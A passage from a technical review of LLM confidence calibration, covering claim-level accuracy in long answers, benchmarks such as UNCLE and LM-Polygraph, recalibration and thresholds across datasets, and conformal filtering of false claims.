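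The share of true claims in biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. If the longer biographies repeat the facts in the shorter ones and make as many claims per word, about 89.5% of the added claims are true. The subject mattered more than the length, since accuracy for 140 subjects other than people, such as viruses, fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the model running out of facts it knows well. Adding text about an unrelated part of a person's life before a section on their career barely changed that section's accuracy. But accuracy was 86.0% when the model wrote 400 words on either early life or career alone, and 88.3% when it divided the 400 words between them. A well-calibrated model should therefore be less confident in the extra details. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, self-evaluation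 and stated confidence fell towards the end of an answer, though the experiment doesn't show whether they fell by the right amount.

These methods still treat each claim separately. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes confidence for interdependent claims as an open problem.

### Biographies and scientific subjects

Bouchard and colleagues compared 500 requests for biographies with 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta answered each prompt once, and then ten more times for the consistency methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article and rejected any claim the article did not contain. GPT-4o regraded a sample of the claims and agreed on 89–92% of them. The table shows averages over the five models.

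| | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded true | 72% | 71% |
| Claims per answer | 23 | 29 |
| Agreement among samples: ECE / AUROC | 0.12 / 0.77 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Stated confidence: ECE / AUROC | 0.16 / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.62 |
| Correlation of an answer's mean agreement with its share of true claims | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The share of true claims is almost the same on both sets, so it can't explain why the consistency method did worse on science and geography. The method's ECE rose for all five models, including the two that were more accurate there.

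For stated confidence, by contrast, accuracy and ECE moved in opposite directions in all five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was five points lower on science and geography, and its ECE was 0.05 higher. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was five points higher on science and geography, and its ECE was 0.06 lower. One would expect this if the models stated about the same confidence on both sets.

The consistency method may give weaker results on the scientific subjects because models' knowledge varies less across them than across the people in the biographies. The researchers chose the 100 subjects in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles, whereas the biographies include both famous and obscure people. On the biographies, as with questions of mixed difficulty, a method can rank claims fairly well just by recognising which people the model knows. The sharp fall in the answer-level correlation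 fits this explanation.

Variation in which facts the samples include is a less likely cause, because the samples varied slightly less on science and geography. Together they contained 2.6 times as many distinct claims as the original answer, compared with 2.9 times for biographies. Grading could also contribute, if models state true facts about a nerve or a law that its article omits. The two sets differ in subject, prompt, length and documentation, so the study does not separate these causes. Regrading the same claims with a web search would at least test the grading explanation.

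### The same facts in short and long answers

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same facts in long and short answers, so only the form of the answer changes. It has about 4,000 prompts for long answers and more than 20,000 short questions, covering people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each long prompt names the facts to include. For example, one might ask for an introduction to *The Godfather* with its director, producer, cast and running time, while each short question asks for one of these. The reference answers come from Wikidata and are the same for both forms.

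Ten models from 2023 and 2024 were told to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. On average, 71% of the facts they stated without expressing uncertainty were right in short answers, compared with 66% in long ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87% to 75% and GPT-4 from 84% to 77%. Qwen2-7B was the only model that did better in long answers, and only slightly.

The models rarely expressed uncertainty in either short or long answers. The researchers asked each short question five more times and counted a fact as unknown to a model if all five answers were wrong. No model expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of its unknown facts. If a reader treats all unhedged statements as equally confident, overconfidence is about five points higher in long answers, because they are less accurate but no more cautiously worded.

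This is the cleanest comparison of short and long answers because the subject, specificity and sources are the same for both. It gives no ECE or AUROC because it records only whether a model expresses uncertainty about a fact. It also sets a low bar for counting a fact as known, since one correct answer in five attempts is enough. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would meet that bar 67% of the time, and expressing uncertainty would then count as a mistake even though the model is usually wrong.

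Yang and colleagues also trained models to express uncertainty. After training on long answers, Llama 3 8B flagged 41% of unknown facts in long answers, up from 1%, and 71% in short answers, up from 2%. After training on short answers, it flagged only 13% in long answers. Good results on a short-answer benchmark may therefore not carry over to long text.

### Low calibration error without discrimination

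In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained models to list the claims an answer will make and state a confidence for each. An important stage used pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidences, so that the model learned to give better confidences and not just truer claims. A later stage rewarded true claims. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after training. FactBench consists of user questions that tend to lead models to make false statements, and Biography uses the FActScore prompts.

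| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 80% | 0.143 | 0.661 | 0.205 | 0.158 |
| LongFact | 70% | 0.201 | 0.625 | 0.267 | 0.209 |
| Biography | 25% | 0.256 | 0.672 | 0.288 | 0.185 |

ECE rises as accuracy falls, while AUROC shows no such trend. Difficulty could explain the rise in ECE, but Liu and Wang did not vary difficulty separately from subject and prompt.

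The last column gives the Brier score if every claim gets the benchmark's average accuracy *a* as its confidence. This score is *a*(1 − *a*), provided that the published accuracy covers the same claims as the other measures. The constant confidence has a better Brier score than the trained model on all three benchmarks and an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot help anyone find the false claims.

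A constant confidence also works only on the benchmark it was fitted to. For this model's claims, a confidence of 0.80 matches the average accuracy on FactBench but is 55 points too high on Biography. Liu and Wang give more weight to AUROC because they think a model can score well on both ECE and the Brier score by predicting the average. This is only partly a fault in the Brier score, because a well-calibrated model that separates true from false claims would score better than any constant.

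Another experiment shows that training can make confidence nearly constant. Rewarding Llama 3.1 8B for true claims and good confidence at the same time made true claims more common and raised about 95% of the stated confidences above 0.9. On FactBench, this model had an accuracy of 84%, an ECE of 0.154 and an AUROC of 0.620. Training for the two goals in separate stages also gave an accuracy of 84%, with an ECE of 0.136 and an AUROC of 0.667. The difference in ECE is small because most claims on FactBench are true.

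Before the new training, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.124 on Biography, with confidence taken from token probabilities. After training, its ECE was 0.189, even though its accuracy had risen from 46% to 66%. Liu and Wang attribute the low initial ECE to uniformly low confidence that happened to match the low accuracy. That can be only part of the reason, because uniform confidence would give an AUROC near 0.5, and the model's AUROC was 0.691 before training and 0.676 after.

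Token probabilities separated true from false claims much less well on LongFact (AUROC 0.591) and FactBench (0.541) than on the third benchmark. After training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 or 0.68 on all three. A difference between datasets can therefore disappear when confidence is estimated differently. However, the trained model also writes different claims, so the comparison does not isolate the change in confidence.

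### What a model leaves out

Nearly all these measures count only the claims in the answer, so a model can improve its results by making fewer risky claims. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, deleting the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, which is more than a third of the true claims.

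Deletion can also make calibration look better. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 for every claim, it is overconfident by 18 points before the deletion and seems perfectly calibrated afterwards, although its stated confidence has not changed. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may find the shorter text more trustworthy because they can no longer see where the model expressed uncertainty. Their software therefore keeps the original answer and the confidence of every claim.

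In Liu and Wang's training, the incentive to leave claims out depends on a number, *ε*. Each claim earns a reward of *z* − *ε*, where *z* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Like a penalty for wrong answers, this makes a claim worth including only if its probability of being true is above *ε*. Adding doubtful claims never lowers the reward when *ε* is 0, and even a certainly true claim earns nothing when *ε* is 1. Liu and Wang obtained the best balance at 0.6, while 1 made the model too cautious.

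FactRBench lists reference claims that a good answer should contain, and an answer's recall is the share of these claims it covers. Raising the confidence a claim needed to stay in the answer increased accuracy and lowered recall. With suitable settings, the trained model was more accurate than the original without losing recall. FactRBench was used only to measure recall, so it adds no evidence on calibration.

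Refusing to answer is the extreme form of omission. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) reports that refusals greatly lowered overall scores on long-answer benchmarks because the responses were much less helpful. Warnings also have a drawback. After training on long answers in the UNCLE experiments, Llama 3 8B correctly stated only 58% of the facts it knew in long answers, down from 82%.

A model can also keep a claim but make it vaguer. In an example from Liu and Wang's instructions, about a clash between police and strikers in Chicago in 1886, the claim that police killed two demonstrators gets a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed several gets 0.95. The vaguer claim is safer but tells the reader less, and counting true claims does not measure this loss of detail. Models have less room to be vague on benchmarks that ask for exact dates and numbers than on those that ask for a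 general description.

UNCLE fixes the list of facts in advance in its prompts, and FactRBench does so in its reference claims, so researchers can see which facts an answer omits. They could also ask the model for its confidence in those facts. Low confidence would suggest that the model omitted them because it was unsure, while high confidence would suggest that it had just selected other content.

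## Using confidence scores on a new dataset

Developers who want to act on confidence scores usually tune them on one dataset and use them on another. They may carry over a threshold for withholding answers, a formula that recalibrates the scores, or only the choice of method. Each of these depends on properties of the first dataset that the second may not share.

### Recalibration when accuracy changes

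Temperature scaling, applied to a single confidence *c*, divides its log-odds by a temperature *T*:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts graded answers by score and fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. Suppose three equally large groups of answers, in order of rising score, are right 50%, 80% and 70% of the time. Isotonic regression gives them confidences of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, merging the last two groups because confidence may not fall as the score rises.

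Suppose a model answers 80% of a dataset correctly and its confidence score is either high or low. The score is high for 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Isotonic regression maps the high score to 0.95 and the low score to 0.33. On a new dataset, the model's accuracy is only 40%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Dataset | High score: share of answers / accuracy | Low score: share of answers / accuracy |
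|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% / 0.95 | 24% / 0.33 |
| New, with the same scores among right answers and among wrong ones | 48% / 0.75 | 52% / 0.08 |
| New, with the same accuracy at each score | 11% / 0.95 | 89% / 0.33 |

In the second row, the old mapping is overconfident by 23 points. A developer who knows the old accuracy *a* and the new accuracy *a′* can repair it by changing the base rate:

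$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

When accuracy drops from 80% to 40%, the odds for each confidence score are divided by six, so 0.95 becomes 0.75 and 0.33 becomes 0.08. This is the earlier reweighting of right and wrong answers, applied to a single confidence score. No single temperature could produce both changes, because 0.95 would need a temperature of about 2.6 and 0.33 would need about 0.3.

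The repair assumes that right answers have the same score distribution on both datasets, and that wrong answers do too. This does not hold for the dataset in the last row, which has more questions on which the model's score is low, so the old mapping is still exact and changing the base rate would create an ECE of 0.25. Grading a sample of the new answers helps to tell the two cases apart. If accuracy is 40%, the assumption implies that 48% of answers will have the high score, and a share near 11% would count against it.

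Several dataset properties break the assumption:

| Change in the new dataset | Score affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Probability of the whole answer | Right and wrong answers both score lower |
| More correct answers per question | Agreement among samples | Right answers score lower |
| Missing details in the question | Agreement and token probability | More wrong answers score high |
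| Familiar but wrong answers | Agreement and token probability | Wrong answers score higher |
| A grader that rejects correct paraphrases | Any | High-scoring correct answers count as wrong |

Changing the base rate multiplies all the odds by one factor, so it cannot undo a change that affects right and wrong answers differently.

### Thresholds chosen on other data

In the example, if a developer accepts only answers with the high score, 95% of the accepted answers are right on the original dataset but 75% are right in the second row. The threshold still rejects 80% of wrong answers in both cases, because that share depends only on the scores of wrong answers.

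Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well this share carries over. They chose thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores on 500 questions and applied them to 1,000 others. For each target share of errors *r*\* from 0 to 1, they compared the target with the share *r* that the threshold actually caught, and averaged the differences:

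$$ARE = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r^* \in R} |r^* - r|.$$

A change in accuracy alone does not affect this average recall error, so a large value means that wrong answers get different scores on the two datasets. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Eccentricity measures how far the sampled answers spread around their centre, and MARS gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer.

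| Score | TriviaQA, threshold from TriviaQA | TriviaQA, threshold from Natural Questions | TriviaQA, threshold from GSM8K | GSM8K, threshold from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, length-normalised | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.088 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Average disagreement between samples | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
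| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.260 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.216 |

The recall errors in the first column are mostly due to chance. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the threshold is based on about 150 wrong answers, and sampling alone produces an average recall error of about 0.03. Verbalised confidence is the exception, probably because a model that states only a few different numbers leaves few thresholds to choose from.

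Average disagreement transferred well from one set of factual questions to another but badly between factual questions and mathematics, whose answers also differ in length and form. Only MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of eccentricity stayed below 0.10 in every comparison.

Training a confidence score on several datasets did not guarantee that its values were comparable across them. LARS is a small model that predicts whether an answer is correct from the question, the answer and the answer's token probabilities. Its training data included all three datasets, but for GPT-4o mini, a LARS threshold set on TriviaQA still missed the target on GSM8K by 0.395 on average.

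Thresholds set on more similar data did not always work better. For 10 of the 16 scores that Bakman and colleagues could compute for GPT-4o mini, thresholds set on Natural Questions worked better on TriviaQA than thresholds set on TriviaQA itself. GPT-4o mini probably makes more errors on Natural Questions, so 500 questions from that dataset give a more precise estimate of the threshold than 500 from TriviaQA.

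### One mapping for many datasets

A developer could fit the mapping to a mixture of datasets instead of a single one. Vashurin and colleagues tested this with LM-Polygraph, their benchmark of uncertainty scores. It spans eleven datasets: four of questions, two of translations, one of summaries, and four of biographies, each in a different language. They combined the training parts of the question, translation and summary datasets and compared four ways of turning an uncertainty score into a confidence between 0 and 1. Two only rescale the scores, by their range or by their rank. The other two also use the graded quality of the outputs, either averaging it within bins or fitting it by isotonic regression.

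The two methods that used quality had a lower squared error for almost every score. Isotonic regression also left the PRR almost unchanged, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Averaging within bins can reorder them, and it lowered the PRR of the number of distinct meanings among the samples by 0.375. It raised the PRR of P(True) by 0.784, presumably because low values of P(True) went with better outputs in the mixture.

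These squared errors are for all the datasets together, but output quality varies widely between datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of outputs from the base model Mistral 7B averaged 0.07 for summaries and 0.84 for translations from French. A mapping that uses only the uncertainty score gives the same confidence to a summary and a translation with the same uncertainty score, so its confidence can be right on average across the datasets but wrong for both summaries and translations.

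### Does the best method stay the best?

The ranking of methods varied between datasets too. The table gives the PRR for Mistral 7B. Claim-conditioned probability counts the words the model might have written instead only if they would change the meaning.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
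| Token probability, length-normalised | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.31 | −0.15 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Average disagreement between samples | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Disagreement does best on the open questions of CoQA and TriviaQA, but not on MMLU, where the model chooses from listed options. Results for GPT-4o mini are similar. On MMLU, its best verbalised confidence method had a PRR of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for the best consistency method. On TriviaQA, consistency had the higher PRR, at 0.60 compared with 0.55 for verbalised confidence.

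Output length accounts for some of this. For outputs of one or two characters, the PRR was 0.71 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.64 for disagreement. For outputs longer than 210 characters, the figures were 0.26 and 0.63. But long and short outputs mostly come from different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

The choice of grader mattered on summaries. Vashurin and colleagues tested a confidence score that compares the summary's probability with and without the article. For Stable LM 2 12B, this score was by far the best when they measured quality by word overlap, with a PRR of 0.61. Its PRR fell to 0.04 when they used a grader that compares meanings.

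Some rankings also depended on the model. On GSM8K, length normalisation lowered the PRR of token probability from 0.47 to 0.31 for Mistral 7B but raised it from 0.35 to 0.43 for Stable LM. On MMLU, average token entropy had a PRR of 0.45 for Mistral and 0.08 for Stable LM. The best method for a dataset with one model may therefore not be the best with another.

### Datasets that affect models differently

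Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of variation more widely in *MetaFaith*, with 16 models and 10 datasets. They studied faithfulness, which here means how well the wording of an answer matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

A grading model rates how decisively each assertion is worded, from 0 to 1, and the agreement of 20 further samples gives the internal confidence. Faithfulness is one minus the average difference between the two. To keep datasets comparable, Liu and colleagues weight ten bins of internal confidence equally in that average. A model that is always fully decisive then scores about 0.5, and most models scored around 0.5 or lower unless the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

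The dataset's effect on faithfulness varied between models. Without such a prompt, OLMo 2 13B was more faithful on ARC-Challenge than on any other dataset, with a score of 0.63, while OLMo 2 7B scored only 0.20 there, its second-lowest result. Across datasets and prompts, faithfulness tended to rise with accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B (rank correlation 0.52) and to fall as accuracy rose for one version of Tulu 3 8B (−0.61). Faithfulness was also positively correlated with question length for some models and negatively for others.

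A regression on all 800 results explained 36.5% of the variance. It included one fixed effect for each dataset, the model's family, size and training, the prompt, and accuracy. The unexplained variance includes noise and any effect that a dataset has on only some models.

Faithfulness and factual calibration were weakly related in most of the models, so evidence about faithfulness applies to factual calibration only by analogy. To recalibrate the models, the researchers fitted a single temperature per model to questions from four datasets, choosing the value with the lowest ECE. In the four models they tested, faithfulness stayed the same or fell on PopQA and stayed the same or rose on MMLU. A single correction for several datasets can therefore help on one and have no effect, or do some harm, on another.

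### Training the model to state better confidence

Recalibration after the fact works with whatever information the score already contains. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to state better confidence. With a stated confidence *p* and an outcome *z*, the reward is

$$z - (p-z)^2,$$

which is the outcome minus the squared error. If the chance of being right is *a*, the expected reward is 2*ap* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = *a*. The model therefore gains by answering correctly and by stating its true chance of success.

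They compared the result with other methods on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three datasets whose questions combine several facts (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA). The table gives combined results for all five datasets.

| Confidence | ECE | Errors with confidence above 0.5 | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 0.357 | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| P(True) | 0.340 | 39.7% | 24.4% |
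| One temperature for all questions | 0.185 | 69.4% | 24.5% |
| A temperature that depends on the question | 0.166 | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Stated after training with the reward | 0.036 | 3.2% | 27.4% |

A model could make few high-confidence errors just by stating low confidence everywhere, but the Brier score rules this out. In another test by Guo and colleagues, the trained model was right 35.8% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.166. Giving every answer the same confidence would have scored no better than 0.230, so the trained model's confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones.

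Part of that separation may come from distinguishing easy datasets from hard ones. The original model's accuracy without access to documents ranged from 6% on MuSiQue to 55% on TriviaQA. Using each dataset's average accuracy as the confidence for all its answers, instead of one constant for all five datasets, would lower the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.165, even though it would not separate right answers from wrong ones within any dataset.

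Guo and colleagues report that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers widened, and that overconfident errors decreased most on MuSiQue and HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, the hardest case, very confident errors almost disappeared, but some wrong answers still had moderate confidence.

When low confidence triggered a search, the trained model searched for 77% of the questions in MuSiQue, 29% in TriviaQA and 25% in Natural Questions. It searched slightly less often on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, even though the original model's accuracy without documents was 29% on Natural Questions and 55% on TriviaQA. Some of the apparent errors on Natural Questions may be correct answers that exact matching rejects, or answers to another reading of the question, and training the model cannot remove those.

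### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that comes with a guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) uses it to remove doubtful claims from long answers, so that a chosen share of the answers (such as 80%) contains no false claims.

The method starts from graded answers to a set of calibration prompts. For each answer, it finds the lowest uncertainty score of any false claim, *V*. A threshold below *V* removes every false claim from that answer. With nine calibration prompts and a target of 80%, the method sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the nine values of *V*. If the new prompt comes from the same source, its own *V* is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of them it lies above the threshold, so the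 answer has an 80% chance of containing no false claim after filtering. With *N* calibration prompts and a permitted failure rate *α*, the chance of success satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P(\text{no false claim remains}) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

This result assumes that no two prompts have the same *V*. With ties, the chance of success could fall below the lower limit, because a false claim whose score equals the threshold stays in the answer. The proof also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and the new prompt would be equally likely in any order. The uncertainty score doesn't have to be calibrated or even informative; a poor score only makes the method remove more true claims. A claim counts as false if the grader labels it false. The grader in this study was GPT-4o, whose labels had an F1 of 0.898 against human judgements on 40 claims.

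The guarantee holds on average over all prompts, so one threshold can be too strict for some topics and too lenient for others. The adaptive version trains a small neural network on a separate part of the data to predict how high the threshold can be for each prompt, using a numerical representation of the prompt. Dividing the scores by this prediction, *τ*(*x*), puts prompts on a common scale. The usual procedure then finds one threshold *q* for the divided scores, so the threshold for prompt *x* is *q* · *τ*(*x*). The average guarantee holds no matter how poor the predictions are.

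Rubashevskii and colleagues generated 300 answers in each of eight categories and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. Each cell gives the share of answers without a false claim, first with one threshold for all prompts and then with the adaptive thresholds. The target was 80%.

| Category | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86% / 81% | 86% / 80% |
| Biographies | 81% / 80% | 75% / 80% |
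| Artworks | 75% / 81% | 65% / 81% |
| Books | 84% / 81% | 86% / 81% |
| Cities | 79% / 80% | 86% / 81% |
| Movies | 84% / 79% | 88% / 80% |
| Landmarks | 73% / 79% | 80% / 79% |
| Events | 78% / 82% | 74% / 78% |

The adaptive thresholds reduced the average distance from the target from 3.6 to 0.9 points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. Setting a separate threshold for each category did slightly better, but the developer must know the category of every prompt. The adaptive results also varied more between splits, typically by five or six points within a category, and a developer with a single calibration set has only one split.

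With a single threshold for all topics, Mistral and Gemma missed the target on different topics. Mistral was close to the target on cities and above it on biographies, while Gemma was six points above it on cities and below it on biographies. In a multiple-choice test on MMLU with Llama 2 7B, a single threshold kept the right option too often in professional medicine and too rarely in clinical knowledge, even though the two topics are related.

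To meet the guarantee, both versions removed about 80% of the true claims, leaving roughly four or five claims per answer. An answer with no claims left counts as a success because it contains nothing false.

The average guarantee covers only prompts like those used for calibration. If every user of the single-threshold Gemma system asked about artworks, 65% of the filtered answers would contain no false claim, instead of the guaranteed 80%. The adaptive version handles that change much better because its training prompts included artworks. Neither version has a guarantee for a ninth category, and a developer would need graded answers to prompts from that category to provide one.
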